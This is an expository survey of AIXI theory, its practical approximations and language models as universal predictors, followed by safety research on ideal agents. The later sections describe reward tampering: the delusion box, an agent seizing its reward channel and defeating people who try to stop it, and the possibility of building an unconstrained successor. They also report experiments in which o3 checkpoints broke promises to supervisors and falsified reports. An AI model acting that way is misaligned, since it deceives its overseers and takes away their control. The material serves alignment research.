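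The theory also requires the agent's hypotheses to include the agent itself, which an ordinary Solomonoff mixture doesn't allow. The paper extends reflective oracles to universes and proves that an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, exists. This is a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the same predictor. No computer can run it exactly, because it covers all computable universes.

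### Empowerment and limited computation

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), by Hayashi and Takahashi, connects Self-AIXI to the idea that intelligent agents seek power. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions influence what it later observes. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that reward maximization and curiosity both lead universal agents to seek and maintain situations that give them many options. They also prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, under what they call suitable conditions.

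Self-AIXI chooses actions by expected reward alone. If a locked room with one button gives a reward of 1 at every step and an open hall with a hundred buttons gives 0.5, an agent that knows this will choose the locked room. Empowerment can therefore explain its behavior only when keeping options open leads to more reward, or when designers add a separate drive to explore. The convergence result also depends on conditions, and the one that Catt and colleagues used for untried actions can fail.

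None of these agents has to limit its computation. Self-AIXI predicts its future actions instead of searching through them, but calculating that prediction exactly requires averaging over every policy in one infinite class and every environment in another. Catt and colleagues suggest using large language models as predictors, but acknowledge that the guarantees no longer hold if the predictor isn't Bayesian.

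Even small errors can accumulate. In the original Self-AIXI proof, the bound on the total loss is the one-step error divided by 1 − γ(1 + α). With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, a lasting error of 0.01 gives a bound of about 0.18. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.005, the same error gives a bound above 1, more than the agent could lose. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves convergence for agents that only approximate their values, but the approximation has to keep improving while the planning horizon keeps growing. A machine with fixed computing power cannot do this indefinitely.

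The agents also improve only their choice of action. Like reflective AIXI, Self-AIXI would not benefit from faster hardware or better code, so it remains an open question how an agent with limited computation should predict a successor that calculates better than it does.

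## Approximations of AIXI, from small games to trained transformers

Like AIXI, the self-predicting agents need more computation than any machine can perform. Hutter's AIXItl, which limits programs to l bits and t steps of computation per action, was the first version that a computer could run in principle.

AIXItl needs computation time of order t · 2^l for every action. With l = 100, it has more than 10^30 programs to run, and a machine running a billion billion of them per second would take tens of thousands of years to choose one action. A program of 100 bits is only as long as about a dozen characters of text. Faster hardware raises the feasible l only slowly, because each extra bit doubles the work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.) estimates that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year through better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms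 combined. If AIXItl could use all of that growth, l would rise by about 3.3 bits a year, and going from 100 bits to 1,000 would take about 270 years.

### A smaller model and a sampled search

Joel Veness and colleagues introduced MC-AIXI-CTW in 2011. Like AIXI, it combines a Bayesian mixture with planning, but it makes both parts small enough to run. It replaces the universal distribution with context-tree weighting (CTW).

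CTW assumes that the chance of the next bit depends only on the last few bits, though how many matter can vary. If the last bit is 1, it may be the only one that matters, but if it is 0, the last three may matter. A binary tree records which cases to distinguish, and each leaf has its own probability that the next bit is 1. The prior over trees comes from a random process that starts with a single leaf and flips a fair coin at each leaf to decide whether to split it, up to a maximum depth. The tree with no splits gets a weight of 1/2 and the tree with one split gets 1/8, so simpler trees get more weight, as shorter programs do in M.

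With a maximum depth of 5 there are 458,330 trees. CTW computes the exact average over all of them while updating only six nodes per bit, because the trees share their parts. At each node above the maximum depth, the probability of the bits seen in that context is

P(node) = ½ · P(bits, if one coin produced them) + ½ · P(left child) · P(right child)

MC-AIXI-CTW predicts percepts from recent actions and percepts using context trees of limited depth, so it cannot learn rules that depend on earlier ones.

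For planning, it samples possible futures from this model instead of searching them all. Within a simulation, the planner picks the action with the highest score, which Aslanides and colleagues give as

average reward so far, scaled to between 0 and 1 + √2 · √( ln T / Tₐ )

where T is the number of earlier simulations that passed through this history and Tₐ is the number that then took action a. Suppose that out of 100 simulations, 90 went left and averaged 0.6, and 10 went right and averaged 0.4. The scores are 0.92 for left and 1.36 for right, so the next simulation goes right. Simulations gradually concentrate on the better action, but the planner never gives up on the other one entirely.

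Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small mazes, tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only part of the board. Without being given the rules, it learned to play most of the small games nearly optimally, but not Pac-Man. These games suit CTW because the last few moves usually contain most of what a player needs to know. The experiments therefore show that AIXI's design works with a modest class of hypotheses, but not whether it would work with a rich one.

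### Exploration in gridworlds

In 2017, Aslanides and colleagues knew of no other substantial experiments with AIXI. They used the same planner in mazes on a square grid, usually 10 × 10, where the agent sees only whether each neighboring tile is a wall. The agent gets a reward of −1 for each step onto an empty tile and −10 for bumping into a wall. One tile looks like the others but gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75. The agent's mixture could not contain every possible maze, because even a 6 × 6 grid with two kinds of tile allows about 70 billion. Aslanides and colleagues therefore built two models by hand. In the first, the agent knows the maze and is uncertain only about the location of the tile with the 100 reward. In the second, it is also uncertain about the contents of every tile.

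AIXI's behavior depended strongly on the model. With the first model, it stayed at the paying tile once it got there, because only one hypothesis remained. With the second, it explored more and earned more on average, although it sometimes left a paying tile to look for a better one. With either model, it had effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In one 20 × 20 maze it settled for a poor tile and never found the best one, much as one would expect from Orseau's theorem about Bayesian agents.

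Among agents that seek knowledge instead of reward, those that sought improbable percepts could get stuck at a source of random noise, which stays unpredictable forever. An agent that sought information gain stopped being drawn to a tile once it had nothing more to learn there. In one run it walked past the tile that gave reward and had discovered more than 90 percent of the maze by step 440.

The scores reflect the planner at least as much as the theory. Thompson sampling did worse than AIXI, although it has a long-run guarantee that AIXI lacks, partly because of the planner's limited range. The gap narrowed when each agent had 100 milliseconds per action instead of an equal number of simulations, because Thompson sampling simulates one environment at a time, which is faster than simulating the whole mixture as AIXI does. The planner also affected AIXI. With a discount factor of 0.99, the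 next 458 steps carry 99 percent of the weight, but the planner usually looked only six steps ahead. AIXI did worse when the tile always gave a reward than when it gave one three times in four, because in the first case it ruled out hypotheses so quickly that the remaining ones were often out of the planner's range.

### Training a network on random programs

Neural networks have since replaced CTW as the most promising way to approximate a universal predictor. Three claims about them are easy to conflate, though the evidence for each differs greatly in strength: that a network can approximate the universal distribution on data chosen for that purpose, that ordinary pretraining on text does the same in general, and that adding planning to such a predictor yields something like AIXI.

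The method behind the claim about chosen data is memory-based meta-learning. A training program picks a source at random, draws a sequence from it, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the log loss of its predictions. It repeats this for millions of sources. If ξ is the mixture of all the sources, weighted by how often the program picks them, the expected loss of a predictor ρ is

entropy of ξ + D(ξ ‖ ρ)

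where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The loss is lowest when ρ equals ξ, so a perfectly trained network would make the same predictions as a Bayesian whose prior is ξ. For example, if the sources are coins with every bias equally likely, a network that has just read seven heads in ten flips should give heads a probability of 8/12. Its weights no longer change after training. It adapts through what it has read.

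If the sources are random programs on a universal machine, ξ is the universal distribution. To generate such data for *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) designed a programming language with seven instructions. They ran random programs for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and recorded at most 256 symbols of output from each. They then trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes, on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences. The networks included transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory. Because the loss ignored everything after a program stopped producing output, the networks were trained to match Solomonoff's normalized predictor.

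Most random programs print nothing interesting. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that sampling programs from almost any computable distribution that gives every program a positive probability still yields the universal distribution of some universal machine. With a better distribution, they got 137 times as many interesting programs. The theorem also means that designing the training data amounts to choosing a reference machine, which is fairly harmless for a predictor but not for an agent.

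Nobody can compute the universal distribution to check the networks against it, so the clearest test used simpler data. On sequences from random context trees, where CTW gives the exact Bayesian answer, the largest transformer matched CTW and the largest LSTM came close. On sequences printed by random programs, every network had a lower loss than a bound calculated from each sequence's program, which the networks never saw. But the bound is loose. If a thousand equally long programs print the same sequence, the ideal predictor's loss is about ten bits below a bound based on one of them.

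Transformers trained only on random programs also did slightly better than chance on tasks such as reversing a string. This is some evidence that they had learned generally useful patterns.

All these results were for sequences of the training length, 256 symbols. At 1,024 symbols, the transformers' predictions broke down, while the LSTMs' got worse more gradually. CTW works at any length. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) suggests that the cause may be how these transformers encoded each symbol's position, since training included no positions beyond 256. A different encoding might fix that, but the failure shows that a model can match a Bayesian predictor on the training distribution without having learned its algorithm. The claim about chosen data is therefore well supported where the exact answer can be computed, but only indirectly supported for random programs.

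### What a small average error can hide

A real network never reaches the minimum loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out what the shortfall can cost. Suppose a network's total expected log loss is at most η bits above that of the ideal mixture ξ. In an environment with prior weight w, they prove that its total squared error is at most about

1.1 · ( log₂(1/w) + η/w )

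The error bound for the ideal mixture needs only a term like the first. If w is one in a million and η is 0.01 bits, this bound is about 14, compared with about 11,000 for the network.

The second term is unavoidable. Suppose the beginning of a sequence has probability one in a million under ξ, and the network's next 10,000 predictions along that sequence are replaced with coin flips. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, and only one sequence in a million is affected, so the expected loss rises by at most 0.01 bits. In the environment that always produces this sequence, however, the replacements add 0.5 to the network's error at each of those 10,000 steps, or 5,000 in all. Solomonoff's bound depends on dominance, and an approximation of ξ can lose dominance on sequences that almost never appear in training.

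Li and Teng prove that the excess error, averaged over environments in proportion to their prior weights, is at most 0.69 · η, here about 0.007. A network can therefore do very well on average and still fail badly in a rare environment. Changing the reference machine can make a rare environment common. If translating between two machines takes c bits, Li and Teng's bound for a network trained on one and tested on the other contains η multiplied by 4^c. For a ten-bit interpreter, 4^c is about a million.

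The theorem suggests giving an important family of tasks a share λ of the training data, which reduces the term that depends on η to the order of η/λ, however rare the family was before. This protects only the families that designers think to include. Li and Teng leave open what happens on sequences longer than those in training.

### Language models as compressors

Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that text, code and mathematics come from so many different processes that training a large language model to predict them produces a rough approximation of a universal predictor, even though the model is not trained on random programs. Their main evidence at scale is compression. Any predictor can serve as a compressor through a standard technique called arithmetic coding. It uses about log₂(1/p) bits to encode a symbol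 to which the predictor gave probability p, so better predictions produce shorter encodings.

Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained on text, to compress images and audio. It reduced images to 48.0 percent of their original size and audio to 21.0 percent, compared with 61.7 percent for PNG, which is designed for images, and 30.3 percent for FLAC, which is designed for audio. Training on text had evidently taught the model to pick up regularities in other kinds of data as it processed them.

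These figures exclude the model itself, which the recipient needs to decompress the file. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while the test data took up one gigabyte. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained much smaller models on 165 gigabytes of text, images or audio. With at most 20 million parameters, these models could beat standard compressors even with their own size included, but they generally did poorly on kinds of data absent from their training. No one has established whether the ability to compress unfamiliar data appears somewhere between 20 million parameters and the billions of the larger models, or depends on the training data.

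*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that low prediction loss does not show that a model weights programs by their length, since a compressor can do well by exploiting repetition and frequencies alone. A cipher, for example, can stretch a 128-bit key into a gigabyte of bits that look random. The universal distribution would encode them in perhaps a few thousand bits, the length of the cipher program plus the key. A language model can't compress them at all unless it breaks the cipher. No efficient predictor comes near the universal distribution on such data, so the claim about pretraining can hold only for regularities that are feasible to find.

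Language models also depart from Bayesian prediction in simpler cases. Suppose a model gives the next coin flip a 0.6 probability of heads, and would raise this to 0.7 after a head or lower it to 0.5 after a tail. Its expected next forecast is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62, but for a Bayesian who regards the order of the flips as irrelevant, it would have to be 0.6. Fabian Falck and colleagues found systematic violations of this kind in leading language models. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* attributes them to imperfect training, since the theory predicts Bayesian behavior only at the minimum of the loss. This explanation is fair, but it means we can't use the theory to determine how Bayesian any actual model is.

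### Simple programs and simple networks

Networks might still favor simple explanations because of how they are built or trained. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite experiments in which untrained networks with random weights tended to compute simple functions. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* connects the training objective to simplicity through prequential coding, which encodes each item using a model fitted to the items before it. If a pattern is complicated, the learner needs many items before it predicts well, and the poor early predictions make the code longer. Part of the total code length therefore reflects the pattern's complexity, and minimizing next-token loss minimizes that total. But complexity here means how hard the pattern is for this particular learner to learn, which need not match the length of the shortest program that produces it.

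The essay *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* outlines an argument that would link the two, by its own account "with a lot of hand waving". Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, proved a rigorous result in this area. Their subject is a statistical model with continuous parameters w, such as a small neural network, and a prior φ over them. The Bayesian evidence is the probability that the model as a whole gives to n observations:

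Z = ∫ φ(w) · p(x₁ | w) · … · p(xₙ | w) dw

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how this integral behaves as n grows. If the observations are independent draws from one source, then under certain conditions, and leaving out a bounded term,

−ln Z ≈ loss of the best parameters + λ · ln n − (m − 1) · ln ln n

The learning coefficient λ measures how much of the parameter space lies close to the best fit. In an ordinary model it equals half the number of parameters, and it is smaller if many different parameters fit equally well. Suppose a model assigns probability ½ + w₁ · w₂ to a 1, and the source is a fair coin. The model fits perfectly whenever either parameter is zero, so the best parameters form a cross instead of a single point, and λ = ½ with m = 2. After a million observations, the two extra terms add up to about 4.3, compared with 13.8 for an ordinary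 model with two parameters.

Troiani and Murfet show that the universal distribution contains something close to this integral. They construct one program that reads random bits and uses them to choose a small cube in the parameter space according to the prior. It prints an observation drawn with the parameters at the cube's center, narrows the cube, and continues. The cubes shrink fast enough that the error in the log probability at step t is at most 1/t². These errors add up to no more than π²/6, so the probability the program gives to any data stays within a factor of about 5.2 of Z, however long the data. It matters that the same program works for every n, because its length is then a fixed cost. By dominance,

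−ln M(x₁…xₙ) ≤ −ln Z + constant

The universal distribution M thus predicts at least as well as Bayesian learning in any such model, up to a constant. Showing that trained networks resemble M would require a bound in the other direction, and none can hold in general, since the data may come from a short program that the model cannot express. The theorem also doesn't cover gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks, which need not find parameters in proportion to their posterior probability. The claim that pretraining approximates M in general therefore remains a suggestive analogy. There is good evidence that large models learn many kinds of pattern, but no measurement of how far they are from M.

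### From prediction to action

MC-AIXI-CTW shows that adding planning to a Bayesian predictor gives a working approximation of AIXI if the hypotheses are simple enough. With a learned predictor, the planner may choose action sequences that were rare in training. For example, if a network learned from histories in which an agent chose among five actions at random, any particular sequence of ten actions has a probability of about one in ten million. By the reasoning Li and Teng apply to rare environments, the guarantee for a planner that settles on one sequence is then about ten million times weaker. Because the planner selects the sequence with the highest predicted reward, it may also choose one whose reward the network overestimates.

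Learning from other people's actions causes a different problem. Suppose a network is trained on records of experts who have seen which of two boxes contains a prize and always open the right one. The network learns that the opened box contains the prize. When it has to choose, it opens a box at random and predicts that the prize is inside, but is wrong half the time. The error arises because it treats its own action as evidence about the box, as though an informed expert had chosen it. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes a proposal by Pedro Ortega to avoid such delusions by updating hypotheses only on the world's responses, not on the agent's own actions. Wyeth and Hutter's third mixture, the one that dominates both AIXI's and joint AIXI's, follows the same rule. Ortega proved that under this rule the agent's behavior departs far from the intended behavior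 only finitely often, but nobody had tested the idea in experiments by May 2026.

A network can also learn from the results of another program's planning. Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict how the chess engine Stockfish evaluates positions from 10 million games. The result played strong chess without explicit search, mostly in positions it had never seen, though not as well as Stockfish. This supports the idea behind Self-AIXI that prediction can replace search, but only for a game with known rules and an expert to copy.

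Language models did less well when they had to act on their knowledge. In LMAct, a set of six interactive tasks by Ruoss and colleagues, leading models could explain how to play tic-tac-toe perfectly but played it badly, and more demonstrations often didn't help. The review still described such performance as brittle in early 2026. Later systems have done much better on some long tasks. Genewein and colleagues mention one project that ported a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. Success at such tasks shows competence, but not that a system weighs all computable hypotheses or plans optimally over them.

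Failing to do so also wouldn't make a system worse at any given task. *From AGI to ASI* stresses that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so one should compare a trained model with AIXI after AIXI has processed the same training data. A large transformer may do better than AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, and AIXI is guaranteed to do better only once the set of tasks is broad enough. Benchmark scores therefore don't measure how close a system is to AIXI. Of the three claims, the one about planning has the least support. There are working examples for small classes of environments, but no theorem or experiment extends them to a pretrained network acting in an open world.

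## Whether safety results about AIXI apply to trained systems

AIXI receives reward as a number in its percepts. Designers use the number to represent something they want, such as a clean room, but AIXI maximizes the number itself. A capable enough agent might find a way to get a high number without cleaning the room. Researchers have worked out when an ideal agent would do this, and have designed ideal agents with guarantees against unwelcome surprises. It is much less clear whether either kind of result applies to a language model trained with rewards.

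### An agent that can edit its own percepts

Ring and Orseau placed an imaginary device, the delusion box, between the agent and the rest of its environment. At each step the agent sends the box a short program along with its ordinary action. The box runs the program on the incoming percept and passes the result to the agent. The initial program changes nothing, but the agent can send one that replaces every reward with 1.

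Let P be the probability the agent gives to having such a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it has one and doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent expects perfect rewards in every world without a box. So the agent uses the box at the latest when

P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work earns 0.5 per step, it is enough for the agent to be two-thirds sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, 91 percent is enough. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this confident. AIXI might stop exploring before then, and a dogmatic prior could keep it away from the box forever, so the argument applies to reward maximizers that have found the box but not to every version of AIXI.

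Other goals have the same weakness. An agent designed to make its percepts show that it has reached some goal will use the box to produce those percepts. An agent designed to predict its percepts correctly will use the box to make them predictable. Ring and Orseau found one exception, an agent designed to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It learns nothing about the world behind the box from percepts that it wrote itself, so it does not use the box. They suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, but their argument concerns only self-deception, and an agent designed to learn everything about the world has no particular reason to avoid harming people.

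A reward maximizer with a delusion box would not become passive, because it replaces only its reward and can use all the other information it receives to watch for threats. Ring and Orseau also give the box to their mortal agent, whose program the environment can overwrite. In a simplified version, the agent gets full reward exactly as long as its program stays intact, and it behaves just like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

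### Why an agent would tamper with its reward

The delusion box assumes that the agent has an easy way to alter its percepts. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, ask instead what an agent could infer from its rewards about what they represent. In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how well things are going in the world. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives the reading as its reward. The agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well, that reward equals the number on the box, as the designers intend, or that it equals the number the camera sees.

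The agent can test this by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. As an article in The Conversation explains, it will then remember a reward that matched the paper instead of the box, and from then on it will try to maximize what the camera sees. No experiment can refute the camera hypothesis, because the agent's reward is always what the camera sees. The test is worthwhile even if the agent considers this hypothesis unlikely. If the box shows 0.6 and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 0.1, holding up the paper has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, because the paper doesn't lower the reward under the other hypothesis.

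The argument that this ends in catastrophe rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person would.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that reward depends on the physical signal.
4. It can tell the two hypotheses apart by an experiment that costs little under either of them.
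5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four lead the agent to take control of its reward. The last two make this disastrous, since people may try to remove the paper, and an agent that plans far ahead gains from making sure they can't.

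The argument depends heavily on Assumptions 3 and 4, and both can fail. Assumption 3 may fail for an agent that has only ever played chess. The simplest hypothesis for that agent is that the world is a chessboard and that winning brings reward. A hypothesis about a memory cell in the computer running the game takes many more bits to specify, though an agent that already models the physical world needs far fewer extra bits. Assumption 4 is doubtful for an agent with a short horizon. If only the next ten steps matter to it, a one-step test may sacrifice a tenth of the reward it could get.

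Assumption 1 contains the most disputed premise. It covers hypotheses about where reward comes from, so it presupposes an agent that thinks about the source of its reward in order to get more of it. Cohen has acknowledged that the wording doesn't make this presupposition clear. AIXI satisfies the premise by definition, but a trained network may not.

### Pessimism and a mentor

One remedy is to build an agent that violates assumption 2 by avoiding experiments whose results it can't foresee. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that ranks its world models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold β. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models.

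Suppose a familiar action is worth 0.6 under every model. A new action is worth 0.9 under a model with 97 percent probability and 0 under another with 3 percent probability. An ordinary Bayesian agent values the new action at 0.87 and takes it. With β = 0.98, the pessimist considers both models, values the new action at 0, and stays with the familiar one. With β = 0.95, it considers only the first model and takes the new action.

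A pessimistic agent learns little on its own, so it can ask a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, to choose an action. To decide whether to ask, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. It asks the mentor when this exceeds its own worst-case value by a random margin, or when its own worst-case value is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking tends to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor flips a coin to choose heads or tails and heads always gives more reward, the agent learns to pick heads more often.

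The agent never tries to become optimal in every environment, so it escapes the theorem that thorough exploration meets every trap. Its own safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognize within set limits of time and memory. For every such event, the class of models contains a double of the true environment μ, which behaves identically until E happens and then gives reward 0 forever. As long as E hasn't happened, no observation can separate the two. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps the double under consideration, so it sees no value in causing E. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

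(1 − β) / (c · w(μ))

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment and c is the weight of the double relative to it. If w(μ) is 0.1 and c is 0.001, β = 0.999999 keeps this probability to 1 percent, but for β = 0.95 the formula gives 500, which guarantees nothing.

This theorem is attractive for safety because nobody has to describe E or even know that it would be bad. But it assumes that the agent's models include the true environment and the true mentor, that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, and that the mentor can be trusted not to cause E.

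### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, April 2026) proposes a simpler design that keeps AIXI's Bayesian planning but changes the rewards the agent considers possible. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is a large number such as 1,000. Once the agent has received good rewards for a long time, it expects them to continue as long as it does familiar things. Trying a new scheme could raise its rewards only slightly and might lead to a reward of −L.

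If q is the probability that a plan leads to a reward of −L at every step from now on, the plan is worth at most

1 − (L + 1) · q

With L = 1,000, this ceiling falls to about 0.5 when q is 0.0005 and to −1 when q is 0.002.

The agent never receives −L, so its caution comes entirely from its prior. For any event that hasn't happened yet and that a short program can recognize, the universal environment mixture contains programs that imitate a normal environment until the event and then give −L forever. These programs have predicted everything correctly so far, so the agent's experience provides no evidence against them. If the event happens and −L doesn't follow, they are ruled out. The remaining programs of this kind have to specify a later occurrence at which to start giving −L, which takes more bits, so the agent gradually becomes less cautious about events that keep happening.

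One of several mentors takes over whenever the agent's best plan is worth −1 or less. So that the agent can learn from the mentors, a randomly chosen one also takes over at step t with probability t^(−1/3). It then acts for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, mentors explore about 19 percent of the time around step one million, and less than half a percent around step one trillion.

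Ebtekar and Cohen prove the following bounds:

- Over the agent's whole life, the expected number of steps at which its value falls to −1 or below is at most L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment.
- The expected number of steps that mentors spend exploring grows no faster than T^(2/3) · log T, where T is the number of steps so far.
- The agent's regret relative to its best mentor is of order T^(2/3 + ε) for any ε > 0, so its average loss per step tends to zero.
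- If L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), the agent never causes an event E until a mentor has done so. K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognizes E, and C is a constant.

Guarding against more complex events requires a larger L, which loosens the other bounds. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the true environment has a complexity of 100 bits. With L = 1,000, the bound allows about 693,000 takeovers for safety. An event that takes 20 bits to recognize requires an L of about a million times 2^C, which allows at least 690 million takeovers, and each further bit doubles that number. Even with L = 1,000 and a single mentor, the performance guarantee's limit on the squared shortfalls rules nothing out until more than 10^25 steps have passed. The agent may do much better than these limits, but nobody has tested this.

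The guarantee assumes that the true environment is in the mixture, that real rewards are never negative, and that the mentors never cause the event. Mentors have to be safe even in situations that they inherit from the agent or from each other. The guarantee also applies to good surprises as well as bad ones, so the agent won't attempt an achievement that is easy to recognize if no mentor is capable of it. The agent might also build a successor that lacks its constraints, and a mentor who took over afterward might be unable to stop it. The theorem rules this out only if a short enough program can recognize when the agent is building the successor.

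### Whether training leads toward AIXI

AIXI Labs, where Wyeth and Ebtekar work, wants to carry designs like these over to agents built from language models. Its launch announcement states the belief that agents trained by reinforcement over long horizons, and still learning as they go, converge toward some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. It concedes that this claim needs more rigor and that both the path and the closeness of the convergence are uncertain. Besides the question of how to model embedded agents that improve themselves, it names three gaps:

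- how limits on computation and model size affect the preference for simple hypotheses
- how an ideal predictor should turn the universal distribution into a probability measure
- whether some other limit-computable predictor is better than Solomonoff's

None of these concerns whether training produces an agent that wants reward, which is the point that critics dispute.

Wyeth provisionally takes what the announcement calls a "modest stance", that AIXI is the minimal model rich enough to capture the problems of aligning a superintelligence. This stance doesn't require convergence. A theory of AIXI can describe an agent that does irreversible damage or interferes with its own training, which textbook theories of reinforcement learning can't do when they assume, as they usually do, that an agent can recover from its mistakes. The modest stance justifies using AIXI to find problems and try out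 remedies, but it gives no reason to expect that a remedy proved for AIXI will work in a trained network.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward shapes a trained system without becoming its goal. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and these are mostly about trash. If the robot later realizes that it could press the button itself, it has no reason to, because it would only be training itself to press buttons and less trash would end up in the bin. Turner argues that selecting systems for high reward doesn't change this, since evolution selected for reproductive success and yet produced people who care about many other things. He agrees that AIXI would seize the button but doubts that any real training process has AIXI as its limit.

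Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without pursuing reward. Suppose an agent faces one unfamiliar video game after another and gets 50 tries at each. It has to treat the score as evidence of what counts as success, guess what raises the score, and act on its best guess. An agent that finds this strategy useful in games is likely to try it elsewhere. One critic answers by describing a monk who correctly predicts that a drug would feel better than any meditation, but refuses it because it would change what the monk cares about. The monk understands where reward comes from but has a different goal.

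Cohen's example is strongest for agents that see their reward while they work. AIXI always sees its reward, but in the usual training of a language model, reward changes the weights and isn't part of the input. Wyeth accepts this but expects it to change, because companies want agents that keep learning during weeks-long tasks, and such agents would benefit from being told how well they are doing. Wyeth adds that it would be no more reassuring if a system instead learned a stranger goal that earned just as much reward in training.

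Turner has since come to consider direct pursuit of reward more likely, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. In 2022, Turner assumed that a system has formed other goals by the time it learns what reward is. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

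### Reward as a message

A different objection, from a commenter on the announcement by AIXI Labs, is that even if one can define a series of ideal agents that converge to AIXI, it doesn't follow that systems trained by today's methods do so. The commenter argues that developers use reward to tell a system what they want, and keep only the training methods that succeed in this. Their task is closer to an assistance problem, in which an agent tries to help someone whose wishes it has to infer from what that person says and does. AIXI solves a problem in which reward has no meaning beyond itself, so the commenter finds it unsurprising that AIXI ignores what developers use reward to communicate.

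The commenter points out that developers have settled on training systems on text and then using reinforcement learning on limited tasks, with a fairly secure reward channel. This makes results easier to judge, and the shared background in human text may make the system's generalizations easier to predict. Developers will be reluctant to give up these advantages. The commenter suggests that showing AIXI is relevant would require a plausible series of agents that get steadily better at assistance until the last one suddenly stops responding to the message.

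Cohen and colleagues had already extended their concern to agents that infer people's goals from behavior, since such an agent also learns only through its sensors. The commenter answers that people know their observations pass through eyes and ears and still learn what others want. Wyeth replies that it would be extremely hard to write a formula that picks out the particular person the agent is supposed to help. "Whoever is typing at this terminal" is short enough, but a capable machine could satisfy it by taking over the terminal. An agent would therefore have to learn what it means to help someone, and it might become capable enough to resist correction before it learned this properly.

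The objection is convincing for tasks that people can check, but weaker for tasks too long or difficult to check, where reward may no longer communicate what people intend. The commenter accepts that current methods may be replaced, but expects any replacement to solve the same communication problem.

Even a trained system that did pursue reward wouldn't automatically inherit the guarantees. Golden Handcuffs works because the universal environment mixture always assigns some probability to a reward of −L, even if the agent has never received one. A neural network trained on records without any such reward lowers its loss by giving −L almost no probability, which removes the caution. Ebtekar and Cohen hope to adapt existing training methods, since networks may approximate Solomonoff's predictor. But an approximation that is good on average can be very bad in rare environments, and the agent's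 caution depends on those environments. Designers could train on invented disasters, but these would cover only the kinds of novelty they thought of. The warnings apply to trained systems under much weaker assumptions, because an agent doesn't have to plan like AIXI to tamper with its grading.

### Evidence from trained models

Researchers can't tell from good behavior alone whether a model is trying to help or to get a high score, because during training both aims usually call for the same actions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. They train two copies of the model on invented documents. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who insist on honesty.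 The other copy's documents swap these preferences. If the first copy puts finishing the task ahead of honesty more often than the second does, the model is following the grader. The researchers use training documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognize the test and choose what it thinks the testers want to see.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run meant to improve capability, with no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool.

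| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promises about as often before it had read any of the documents as it did when it believed the grader wanted completion, so this belief changed little. The belief that the grader wanted honesty did change its behavior. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

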